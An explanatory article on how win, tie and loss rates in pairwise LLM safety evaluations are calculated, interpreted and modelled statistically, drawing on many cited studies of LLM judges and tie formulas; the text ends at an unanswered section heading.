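# What pairwise win and tie rates can and cannot show about AI safety

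## What do win, tie and loss rates report?

Pairwise safety evaluation compares how safely two language models (programs that write text in reply to a text prompt) respond to the same requests. Both models answer every prompt in a test set. A judge then reads the two answers side by side and says which is safer, or calls a tie. The evaluators publish the percentages of comparisons that the tested model won, tied and lost. These are its win, tie and loss rates, and they add up to 100%. In early work the judges were paid crowdworkers, but today the judge is usually another language model, called an LLM judge, which is faster and far cheaper.

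Researchers mostly use pairwise comparisons to check a change to a model, such as a new training technique. The change may be meant to make answers safer, or to make them more useful without making them more dangerous. The reported percentages need explanation because papers use different formulas to combine wins, ties and losses into a single headline number. The same three counts can produce results as far apart as 54.5% and 97%.

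### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation starts with prompts that could draw out harmful answers. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used 939 prompts from DoNotAnswer, a collection of requests that a responsible model should not comply with, and the 3,267 English prompts from LinguaSafe, a multilingual set. Another common source is *BeaverTails* (2023), a large collection of questions and answers that crowdworkers labelled for safety.

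Each prompt then needs two answers, one from the tested model and one from the baseline, the model it is compared against. The baseline can be an earlier version of the same model. The SHARD technique, for example, rewrites a sensitive prompt to make its legitimate purpose clear, has the model revise its answer with that purpose in view, and trains the model on the revised answers. Its baseline is the same model before that training. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) compares an original, possibly harmful answer with a corrected version, so a "win" there means the correction helped.

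The judge receives the prompt, both answers and an instruction that varies from paper to paper. Manoranjan and colleagues ask their judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B, to flag the more harmful answer and allow it to call a tie. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, also allow ties but tell their judge to "make as many determinations as possible that they are not equal". *STARS* (2025) forbids ties. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, have the judge score each answer from 0 to 10, and the comparison is based on those scores, with equal scores presumably counting as ties. These four instructions could produce quite different tie rates on identical answers.

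The order of the answers also matters, because an LLM judge may favour whichever answer comes first or second (position bias). Chittepu and colleagues swap the order at random. *STARS* runs each comparison three times, shuffling the order independently each time, and reports the average. A stricter method shows the judge every pair in both orders and counts a win only when the two verdicts agree.

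Finally, the evaluators add up the verdicts, usually one per prompt and all with equal weight. A win over an answer that would help someone build a weapon therefore counts as much as a win over a slightly tactless one. A severity scale would record that difference.

### Why harm gets its own question

The more helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the more harmful one, so asking a judge which answer is better overall mixes two conflicting criteria. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) therefore collected two separate sets of human choices. Crowdworkers chatted with models and saw two possible replies at each turn. Those on the helpfulness task picked the better reply, while those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more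 harmful reply. Models trained to predict choices on one criterion did much worse than chance on the other. The researchers left ties out of these data. They also ran a separate set of comparisons between models and converted the resulting win rates into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge the same pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's choices between answers.) In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and points out the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organised. The complete answer wins on helpfulness and the refusal wins on harmlessness, so an annotator who can give only one verdict has to decide privately which matters more. Asking separate questions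 modestly improved agreement between annotators, to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference. They still disagreed on about a third of the safety judgements. For the final evaluation, the team used GPT-4 as a judge alongside humans, an early example of a practice that has since become routine.

Helpfulness and harmlessness are not always judged separately. In the harmlessness instruction that Chittepu and colleagues use, a response that already meets the safety criteria "should aim to provide more helpful information", so the more useful of two safe answers can win on harmlessness.

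### Four ways to summarise the same counts

Suppose a test has 100 prompts, and the tested model wins 12, loses 3 and ties 85. Let W, L and T be the numbers of wins, losses and ties, and let N be their total. Four summaries of these counts are common.

| Summary | Formula | Tested model | Baseline | Value for an even match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive win rate | W / (W + L) | 80% | 20% | 50% |
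| Half-tie win rate | (W + T/2) / N | 54.5% | 45.5% | 50% |
| Net win rate | (W − L) / N | +9 points | −9 points | 0 |
| Win-or-tie rate | (W + T) / N | 97% | 88% | 92.5% with 85 ties |

The decisive win rate uses only the 15 decisive comparisons, those that ended in a win or a loss. It makes the tested model look dominant, but it would still be 80% if the model had won 4, lost 1 and tied 95, or won 80, lost 20 and tied none. The half-tie win rate gives each side half of every tie. The net win rate carries the same information, since the half-tie rate is always 50% plus half the net rate (here 50% + 4.5% = 54.5%). Ties pull the half-tie rate towards 50% and the net rate towards 0, so results near those values can mean that the models rarely differ or that they differ often and in both directions.

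A win-or-tie rate counts every tie in full for the model it describes. The tested model is at least as safe as the baseline on 97% of the prompts, and the baseline is at least as safe as the tested model on 88%. These figures add up to 185% because both include the 85 ties. With that many ties, an even match would give each model 92.5%. The value that marks an even match changes with the tie rate, so readers need to know the tie rate to tell which model is ahead.

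### What papers print

Published papers use several of these formulas, often calling the result simply a "win rate". Lou and colleagues report a net rate, subtracting losses from wins and dividing by all comparisons. Their harmlessness figures go as low as −32.7%, which is impossible for a share of wins. Their headline harmlessness result of 36.0% means that wins exceeded losses by 36 percentage points, equivalent to a half-tie win rate of 68%. A reader who mistook the 36.0% for a share of wins would see it as a defeat.

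*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining models trained towards different goals. It calculates win rates by leaving out ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses. At one training setting, the combined model scores 53.1% on harmlessness against its reference model, but because ties are left out, that figure could be based on nearly every prompt or only a handful. *STARS* uses the same formula, but its judge is not allowed to call ties, so its win rate covers every comparison.

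*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a new way to design the reward signal that steers a model. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 random prompts, in random order, and the paper reports how often the new method won or tied against each of three baselines. The averages run from 66.65% to 69.6%. A win-or-tie rate of 66.65% means the method lost 33.35% of comparisons, so it won more often than it lost only if fewer than 33.3% were ties. For the lowest single result, 59.3%, the limit is 18.6%. GPT-4 also scored helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy, creativity and other qualities together, so the rate is not strictly a safety result.

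The most useful practice is to print all three shares, as Chittepu and colleagues do. They compared their method with Safe RLHF on a small Llama model. On 100 random prompts the harmlessness verdicts were 29% losses, 25% ties and 46% wins. On a second set, sorted by type of harm, where the judge weighed harmlessness, helpfulness and detail together with priority for harmlessness, they were 16.87%, 55.42% and 27.71%. From these triples a reader can work out any summary:

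| Test | Decisive | Half-tie | Net | Win-or-tie | Safe RLHF's own win-or-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random prompts | 61.3% | 58.5% | +17.0 | 71.0% | 54.0% |
| Prompts by type of harm | 62.2% | 55.4% | +10.8 | 83.1% | 72.3% |

From the first test to the second, the decisive rate hardly changes, the net rate falls by about a third, and the win-or-tie rate rises by 12 points. A paper that reported only one of these rates could therefore describe the second result as similar to the first, weaker or stronger, depending on the rate. Papers do sometimes report only one rate. Manoranjan and colleagues give wins, losses and the difference between them for helpfulness, but their main table gives only the tie rate for harmlessness.

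### Scoring each answer by itself

The other way to measure safety, absolute or pointwise scoring, uses no baseline. The judge sees one answer at a time and grades it against a fixed rule or scale. This usually gives an unsafe rate, the share of answers that break the rule. In *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), for example, a judge model marks each answer as harmful or not; for a set of 900 medical prompts, that judge is Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model built to classify text as safe or unsafe. Some papers mix the methods. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) measures helpfulness by wins over all samples (12% in the example above) and safety by the share of answers flagged unsafe, which it calls a "safety score" although lower is better. Dai and colleagues applied both methods to harmlessness. Human judges placed the final model 238 Elo points above the starting model, which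 by the standard conversion means an expected win share of about 80%, the same as the decisive win rate in the 12/3/85 example. Crowdworkers who labelled answers one by one found that the harmful share had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, percentages that cannot be calculated from the Elo gap.

### Three claims a reader may want

People who consult win, tie and loss rates usually hope to learn that the tested model is safer than the baseline, that it is no less safe than the baseline, or that it is safe. These claims differ in strength and need different evidence, but people can confuse them without noticing when they write or read a sentence like "the model preserves safety".

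"Safer than the baseline" is a claim about the balance of wins and losses. In the example, 12 wins against 3 losses favor that claim, but how strongly 15 decisive comparisons can support it is a statistical question.

A helpfulness method normally needs to be no less safe than the baseline. That standard allows any number of ties but limits losses, so the relevant figure is the 3% loss rate, not the 97% win-or-tie rate. Someone has to decide how many losses are acceptable, and how bad they may be, before the loss rate can be used to judge the method. A high win-or-tie rate doesn't show that a method meets the standard, because both models in a comparison can have one. In the same data, the baseline was at least as safe as the method on 88% of prompts. The Safe RLHF model was also at least as safe as its rival on most prompts in both tests above, although it lost more comparisons than it won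 in each.

None of the four rates can show whether a model is safe, because they compare it with another model rather than with a safety standard. Suppose the baseline gives usable instructions for every dangerous request. The tested model could tie on 85 prompts by doing the same, win on 12 by leaving out a step, and lose on 3 by adding one. Two models that refuse nearly everything and differ only in the occasional careless phrase could produce the same counts. Telling the two pairs apart requires an unsafe rate or some other absolute score.

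## What does a tie mean?

Evaluators record all ties the same way, so a tie rate combines ties that have different causes. Some come from the answers, some from the judge, and some from the rule that turns the judge's output into a verdict.

### Six situations with one label

The examples in this table are invented.

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| Both answers are safe | A user asks how to get rid of old medicines. One answer suggests a pharmacy, the other a council collection point. |
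| Both answers are equally unsafe | A user wants a forged doctor's note, and both models write one. |
| Two near-identical refusals | A user asks how to track an ex-partner's phone. One model replies "I can't help with that", the other "Sorry, I can't help with this". |
| A real difference that the judge cannot see | Two answers give different maximum doses of a painkiller. One dose is dangerous, but the judge does not know which. |
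| A verdict that flips with the order | The judge prefers answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, so the evaluators record a tie. |
| Equal scores on a coarse scale | The judge gives both answers 4 out of 5. On a 100-point scale it would have given them 78 and 84. |

A plain tie label doesn't show whether both answers were safe or both unsafe, but some evaluations separate the two. Search Arena, a public website where people compare AI systems that search the web, lets voters mark both answers as good or both as bad. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,103 of its single-question comparisons. Voters chose an ordinary tie in 20.5% of them and rejected both answers in another 11.4%, so rejections of both answers made up more than a third of all ties.

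Near-identical refusals are safe, but they show little about how the two models would differ on a request that neither refuses. Such refusals are probably common when the baseline is an earlier version of the tested model, since the two share most of their training.

Scoring rules can create ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that the same judge gave equal scores to 59.8% of pairs when it graded each answer alone, but called only 3.9% of those pairs ties when it compared the answers directly. Finer scores make exact ties rarer, as *TrustJudge* (2025) points out, but evaluators can then choose a tolerance and count any smaller gap as a tie, so the tie rate depends partly on these settings. A tie can also result from a technical failure. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of language models in Lao, records a tie if the judge's output is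 still unreadable after a second attempt.

### Evidence that ties come from the prompt

Rating systems for language models usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on three public datasets of human votes: 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of search systems and 30,000 of models that read images. Draws made up between 30% and 40% of the votes in each dataset.

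The Elo system counts a draw as half a win, so a draw between two models with different ratings moves those ratings closer together. A model rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76, so a draw, which scores 0.5, leaves it 0.26 short. If ratings can change by at most 32 points per game, a common setting in chess, the model loses about 8 points and its opponent gains about 8.

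The researchers went through the votes in time order, predicted each outcome from the current ratings, and updated the ratings. They did this for Elo and three other rating systems, once with updates for draws and once without. Both versions still had to predict draws. Leaving out the draw updates improved accuracy by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the system, and Elo improved most. Dropping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come simply from using less data.

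These gains are small, and the predictions are still weak. In one typical case, accuracy rose from 46.28% to 47.29%. The gains show that moving the ratings closer together after a draw made predictions slightly less accurate, but a better rule might still get useful information from draws.

To find what does predict a draw, a second analysis used GPT-4.1 to rate 3,000 of the text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty (a risk ratio of 1.37) and on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity (1.35). If 35% of other comparisons ended in draws, a ratio of 1.37 would mean about 48% on the easiest prompts. Any model can answer a very easy question, and a question with one correct answer leaves little room for two good answers to differ. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect. The risk ratio dropped only in the tenth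 of comparisons with the widest gaps, to between 0.89 and 0.96.

### Evidence that ties come from close models

Lee (2026) reached a different result in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, using votes from Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind. Lee examines how many votes are needed to detect a small difference between two models, and measures that difference by the margin, which is how far the decisive win rate is from 50%. A model that wins 60% of decisive comparisons has a margin of 0.10.

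Lee examined the 34 pairs of models that had at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less. Across all 34 pairs, the correlation between tie rate and margin was −0.575, so ties tended to be rarer when the margin was larger. With so few pairs, the estimate is imprecise (a standard approximation puts the correlation between about −0.76 and −0.29), but the correlation is fairly clearly negative.

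The main analysis drops ties. As a check, Lee recalculated the margins with each tie counted as half a vote for each side, and again with every tie counted as a loss for the same model in the pair. The table shows the results for a close pair, one with a smaller margin than about 90% of the others. The last column gives the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

| Treatment of ties | Margin | Votes needed |
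|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.133 | 186 |
| Half a vote to each side | 0.105 | 300 |
| Count them against one model | 0.093 | 385 |

Counting a tie as half a vote for each side multiplies the margin by the share of comparisons that are decisive. At a tie rate of 21.1%, a margin of 0.133 becomes 0.133 × 0.789, or 0.105. The vote counts are also closer than they look, because the 186 votes must all be decisive, and collecting that many at this tie rate would take about 236 votes in total.

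Lee mainly warns that a comparison is often inconclusive just because it has too few votes. Lee does not conclude that frequent ties prove two models equal.

### Can both findings be right?

Lee compares tie rates across pairs of models, each with hundreds of votes, while Tang and colleagues analyze single votes. A factor can explain much of the variation between averages and still predict single votes poorly. But this difference cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree, because Tang and colleagues also grouped their votes by rating gap. A near-doubling of the tie rate among closely rated models, like the one Lee found, should have been visible in those groups.

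A more important difference is how unequal the models were. In Lee's median pair, the stronger model won 82% of decisive votes. In the text dataset that Tang and colleagues used, ratings correctly predicted the winner of only about 61% of decisive votes, which suggests most of the models were fairly evenly matched.

A standard formula for comparisons with ties, published by the statistician Roger Davidson in 1970, shows why this matters. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, use a version of it to study judges. If p is the decisive win rate, the formula can be written as:

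tie rate = ν√(p(1 − p)) / (1 + ν√(p(1 − p)))

The number ν (the Greek letter nu) stands for tie propensity, how readily a judge declares a tie whatever the answers. Suppose ν is 1.08, which gives a tie rate of 35% for an even match:

| Decisive win rate of the stronger model | Predicted tie rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35.0% |
| 61% | 34.4% |
| 76% | 31.5% |
| 82% | 29.3% |

The formula predicts that the tie rate barely changes between an even match and a 61% win rate. At a 76% win rate, it is still about nine-tenths of its starting value, similar to the ratios that Tang and colleagues found for their widest gaps. Their flat result is therefore what the formula predicts for models of similar strength. Lee's tie rate falls more steeply than the formula predicts. It should fall from 21.1% to about 17% at an 82% win rate, but the median across Lee's pairs was 11.4%. The 21.1% figure comes from only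 six pairs in the study's main analysis, so chance may account for part of the difference.

The studies may also count different things as ties. On Search Arena, ordinary ties and "both bad" votes together make up 31.9% of comparisons. That is within the 30–40% that Tang and colleagues report, so their draws probably include both. Lee's much lower rates may include only ordinary ties. People are likely to reject both answers when a prompt is hard, whatever the gap between the models, so counting "both bad" votes as ties would weaken any link between ties and how closely matched the models are.

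Safety evaluations usually compare a model with a slightly different version of itself, so the two are roughly evenly matched and their tie rate depends mostly on the prompts and the judge. Suppose two models tie on 40 of 100 difficult prompts. If the evaluators add 100 easy prompts and the models tie on 95 of them, the tie rate rises from 40% to 67.5%, although neither model has changed.

### Some judges rarely call a tie

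Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge their Search Arena comparisons. It called a tie in 4.25% of them, while human voters had chosen either kind of tie in 31.9%. Even if every GPT-4.1 tie had matched a human one, it would have missed about 87% of the human ties. This was partly because its instructions reserved ties for answers that cite the same sources and give nearly identical information. When people chose a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed with them about two-thirds of the time. It picked the opposite winner in 1,102 comparisons and almost never used a tie to indicate uncertainty.

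Judges also differ widely in how often they call ties. Ai and colleagues inserted the same advertisement at different places in an otherwise fixed answer, then asked eight language models to compare the versions. Two of the six questions were which version better preserved the usefulness of the rest of the answer and which was better overall. The table gives each judge's tie rate on these two questions when the advertisement was labeled "sponsored". The last column shows how often the judge called a tie when the human annotator had done so, across all six questions.

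| Judge | Ties on usefulness | Ties on overall preference | Human ties matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.1% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 18.2% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 20.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 23.8% | 0.6% | 13.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 49.5% | 2.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 69.9% | 2.7% | 26.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 72.3% | 0.2% | 28.4% |

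Judges shown identical pairs differed widely in how often they called a tie on usefulness, from under 1% to over 72% of the time. Llama-4-Maverick called the most ties on usefulness but almost none on overall preference, so a judge's tie rate on one criterion is a poor guide to its rate on another. Even the judges that called many ties missed most of the pairs that humans had called ties.

Disagreement about ties makes judges look less consistent with one another. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, pairs of language-model judges gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of comparisons. Agreement rose to between 82% and 91% when the researchers counted only comparisons in which neither judge called a tie.

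### Verdicts that flip with the order

A study can record ties even when the judge has to pick a winner. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to choose a passage each time. If its two choices conflicted, the researchers recorded a tie. Tie rates ranged from about 24% to 45%.

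The researchers had chosen pairs that human assessors had graded differently, so these ties were not evidence that the passages were equal. Even when one passage had the top grade for its query and the other was irrelevant, nearly a third of the pairs ended in a tie. Ties were also common when the model was confident. In about 75% of them, it assigned a probability above 95% to its choice in both orders, although the choices conflicted. When the verdicts agreed, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. The judges therefore failed mainly by missing differences, and they seldom preferred the worse passage in both orders.

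Larger models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, their eight judges' verdicts did not match on an average of 31% of comparisons, and the most stable judge's did not match on 24%. Averaging the two orders, as *LaoBench* does, gives each model half a win when the verdict flips, the same as a declared tie.

An order-flip tie rate can also understate how often a judge sees no difference. If a judge guesses at random when unsure, its verdict will flip only half the time, and the rest of its unsure cases will count as wins or losses. All of its unsure cases will count as ties if it always picks the first answer when unsure, because its verdict will then flip every time.

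### When a tie is the right verdict

To tell whether a tie is a mistake, evaluators need to know the correct verdict. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built pairs of answers for which they knew the correct verdict. They were studying the tendency of language-model judges to favour answers with source labels and citation marks, even when these add nothing. The usual remedy is to tell the judge to ignore such features, and the researchers wanted to know what else that instruction changes.

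They interpret a tie differently for three types of pair:

- **Equivalent pairs** have the same content, but one answer also displays citations. A tie is correct.
- **Borderline pairs** have the same final answer and main evidence, but one is slightly more specific. Human annotators mostly called these ties too, so a tie is a reasonable expression of uncertainty.
- **Clearly unequal pairs** have the same correct final answer, but one leaves out a necessary step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. A tie here means that the judge has lost a real difference, which the researchers call a loss of resolution.

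In one clearly unequal pair, both answers correctly say that the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico. One answer's evidence describes a group called the Mascogos, and that answer explains their connection to the Black Seminoles. The other answer displays citations but omits the connection.

With no warning about citations, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of equivalent pairs. Under the strictest instruction, it correctly called a tie every time. But that instruction also produced ties on clearly unequal pairs, a problem that testing only equivalent pairs would have missed. The next table shows how often each judge called a tie on the unequal pairs under four of the five instructions and an alternative two-step method.

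| Judge | No warning | Ignore citations | Correctness first | Strictest | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.0% | 28.5% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5% | 17.0% | 21.0% | 85.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 74.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 57.0% | 48.0% | 3.5% |

The strictest instruction tells judges to call a tie when two answers reach the same correct conclusion and differ only in supporting detail or presentation. A judge that calls ties under this instruction is mostly following it, and Zhao and colleagues treat the instruction as a stress test. Ties in the "correctness first" column are more worrying because that instruction explicitly lets judges separate two correct answers by how complete their support is. Claude and DeepSeek each still called ties in more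 than a fifth of the comparisons, and Gemma in more than half. Humans had also called a tie in few of these cases. Claude called ties on 42 of the 100 pairs, and by the paper's figures humans had called a tie on only about 5 of those 42.

The two-step method avoids most of the loss. The judge first converts both answers into a fixed form that leaves out the citations but keeps the claims, the reasoning and any gaps in the support, then compares the two forms. This costs more than five times as much as a single judgement. The first step may do part of the judging, since it notes what support is missing, so we cannot tell from the results how much the separate comparison contributes.

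Safety evaluators could check their own judges in a similar way by mixing in pairs with known answers. Some pairs would contain two equivalent refusals. In others, one refusal would also include a harmful detail. If a judge rates many pairs of the second type as ties, it has probably missed similar differences among the ties in the main test.

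## How should ties enter the statistics?

Evaluators who compare only two models can report the shares of wins, losses and ties and let readers weigh the ties. Leaderboards cover dozens of models, and many pairs are rarely compared directly, so their makers use a statistical formula to give each model a single number, its strength. They must decide what a tie implies about strength. Evaluators comparing two models face the same decision if they report an Elo gap. In the example of 12 wins, 3 losses and 85 ties, the four usual ways of treating ties put the tested model from 31 to 241 Elo points ahead.

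### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most of these methods build on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the tested model has strength a and the baseline has strength b, then:

P(tested model wins) = a / (a + b)

The odds of a win are therefore a to b. Only this ratio matters, since doubling both strengths changes nothing. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, gives the conversion to the chess scale, which amounts to:

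Elo gap = 400 × log₁₀(a / b)

The formula has no place for ties, so evaluators either drop them or count them as half a win for each side. If the strengths are meant to describe all 100 prompts, either choice makes an assumption about how the tied prompts would split if the judge had to pick winners. Dropping ties assumes they would split four to one, like the decisive ones, while counting halves assumes they would split evenly.

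### Two formulas with a place for ties

In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed that a judge perceives the difference between two items with some random error, and calls a tie when the perceived difference is too small to notice. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, who adapted the idea for training language models, quote the original term, a "threshold of sensory perception". The formula is:

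P(win) = a / (a + θb)

P(loss) = b / (b + θa)

P(tie) = 1 − P(win) − P(loss)

The number θ (theta) sets the threshold. At θ = 1 there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. A larger θ makes both wins and losses less likely.

Davidson objected in 1970 that this breaks a principle known as Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of a win against a loss should always be a to b, however many ties there are. Davidson's own formula keeps those odds and adds a tie term proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths, √(ab):

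P(win) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(loss) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

This is the formula from the previous section written in terms of strengths, and ν is the same tie propensity. Chen and colleagues write 2ν where this version has ν, so their values of ν are half as large. Under both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, ties become rarer as the gap in strength widens.

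Both papers illustrated their formulas with an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon. Agresti (1992) reprints the results in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*. The secretaries had no preference in 43 of the 300 comparisons, about 14%. At that tie rate, if one side won four times for every loss, all four treatments would give gaps between about 200 and 241 Elo points. The choice of treatment matters far more when 85% of comparisons are ties.

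### Fitting the example

With ties dropped, the strength ratio is 12/3 = 4. With half-ties it is 54.5/45.5, or about 1.2.

Davidson's formula also gives a ratio of 4, because dividing P(win) by P(loss) leaves only a/b. The ties affect only ν, which is 85/√(12 × 3), or about 14.2.

Rao–Kupper takes one more step. The formula makes the odds of winning, against not winning, equal to a/(θb), and the data put them at 12 to 88. The odds of losing are b/(θa), or 3 to 97. Dividing the first by the second removes θ:

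(a/b)² = (12/88) / (3/97) = 4.41

Agresti states that one side's odds of winning equal the other side's odds times the square of the strength ratio. Dividing the two odds and taking the square root therefore gives the strength ratio, about 2.1. Multiplying the odds instead of dividing them gives θ, about 15.4.

| Treatment | Strength ratio | Elo gap | Ties the tested model would win if the judge had to choose |
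|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 4.0 | 241 | 68 of 85 |
| Davidson | 4.0 | 241 | 68 of 85 |
| Rao–Kupper | 2.1 | 129 | 56 of 85 |
| Half-ties | 1.2 | 31 | 42.5 of 85 |

The last column shows where the treatments differ. It is calculated by removing the tie option (θ = 1 or ν = 0) and assuming the fitted strengths stay the same. Evaluators could check this assumption by showing the judge the tied pairs again, with the answers in random order, and requiring a choice. A judge that sees no difference might still choose by position or style, so the result would need careful interpretation.

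### Why identical counts give different gaps

Under Rao–Kupper, the fitted threshold is about 475 Elo points and the true gap is 129. The judge therefore calls a win only when random error adds at least 346 points in the tested model's favour, and a loss only when the error is at least 604 points the other way. Both are uncommon, but the first is four times as common as the second. A modest gap can therefore produce a lopsided win–loss ratio when the judge calls a winner only in extreme cases.

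The gap depends on the tie rate in a different way under each treatment, even when the tested model always wins four decisive comparisons for each one it loses:

| Wins / losses / ties | Drop ties or Davidson | Rao–Kupper | Half-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 / 0 | 241 | 241 | 241 |
| 40 / 10 / 50 | 241 | 156 | 108 |
| 12 / 3 / 85 | 241 | 129 | 31 |
| 4 / 1 / 95 | 241 | 123 | 10 |

As the tie rate approaches 100%, the half-tie gap shrinks towards zero. The Rao–Kupper gap levels off at 120 points, because its strength ratio approaches 2, the square root of 4.

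The counts cannot show which formula is right. Rao–Kupper and Davidson each have two adjustable numbers, and any two of the shares determine the third, so both formulas reproduce 12/3/85 exactly. Adding more models would not easily settle the question, because the formulas make similar predictions. Suppose a third model is as far ahead of the tested model as the tested model is ahead of the baseline. Davidson's formula then predicts that the third model will beat the baseline on 21.7% of prompts, lose on 1.4% and tie on 76.9%. Rao–Kupper predicts 22.3%, 1.5% and 76.3%. Telling those predictions apart would take roughly 20,000 comparisons, even if the fitted numbers were exactly right.

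Most of the gap between 241 and 129 points therefore comes from a difference in units. Readers who know Elo from chess can easily misread the 241 points, because a lead of that size in chess means an expected score of 80%. In the Davidson fit, the tested model's expected score is still 54.5%, counting ties as half. Only the table's 31-point figure, which counts ties as half-wins, gives the right expected score under the chess conversion.

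The treatment of ties affects the order of models on a leaderboard less than it affects the gaps between them. In Davidson's formula, the data affect a model's strength only through its wins plus half its ties. So if every pair of models meets equally often, Davidson's formula ranks the models in the same order as counting each tie as half a win, even if the gaps differ.

Different ranking methods also gave similar results in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared 72 methods, including Bradley–Terry and both tie formulas, on 20 language models. Each model had attempted 30 questions from each of four mathematics tests, 80 times per question. On a scale where 1 means identical order, the methods' average agreement with a ranking by accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.95. The data were unusually complete and the answers were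 marked objectively, so agreement may be weaker with sparse judge verdicts.

### Testing tie formulas on chatbot votes

In the best-known large test of tie formulas on language models, from December 2024, Ameli and colleagues used about 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons, of which 20.4% were ties. They extended the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas to let the tendency to tie vary between pairs of models. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, too many to give each an independent threshold, so the extension calculates the thresholds from a few numbers for each model.

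This extension fitted the votes substantially better than a single tie parameter for all pairs. Part of the improvement was guaranteed because the single-parameter formula is a special case of the extended one, but it makes sense that the tendency to tie would vary between pairs. A model and a retrained copy of it probably tie more often than two unrelated models of the same strength.

Ameli and colleagues also allow the models' performances to be correlated. Their generalised Rao–Kupper formula divides the gap between two models' average strengths by a measure of how much the difference in their performances varies. A given gap is therefore easier to detect when the two models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts.

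Later researchers have applied the method more often than they have tested it. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) uses the generalised Rao–Kupper formula to rank recommendation systems by preferences simulated by a language model. When LMArena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, released the code behind its leaderboards, the package offered Bradley–Terry and an extension that adjusts for features such as writing style, but no separate formula for ties.

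Statisticians still object in principle to counting a tie as half a win. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes this as a common heuristic and recommends a formula that includes ties explicitly, such as Davidson's. It also warns that both Bradley–Terry and Davidson rank models in a single order. If A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of strengths can describe the results, however ties are treated.

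A newer approach models the judge's decision in two steps. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) ask a language-model judge to name the features on which two texts differ and say which text is stronger on each. Their formula, which is closely related to Davidson's, first gives the probability that the judge mentions a feature. This probability rises with the size of the difference between the texts on that feature. The formula then gives the probability that the first text wins on that feature, with a correction for position bias.

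The method gives each feature its own baseline for how readily the judge mentions it. This would suit safety judges, because the same judge can call ties on most pairs for one question and almost none for another. In a test with 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered all the features the researchers planted, but nobody appears to have tried it on harmful answers yet.

### Could 12 against 3 be luck?

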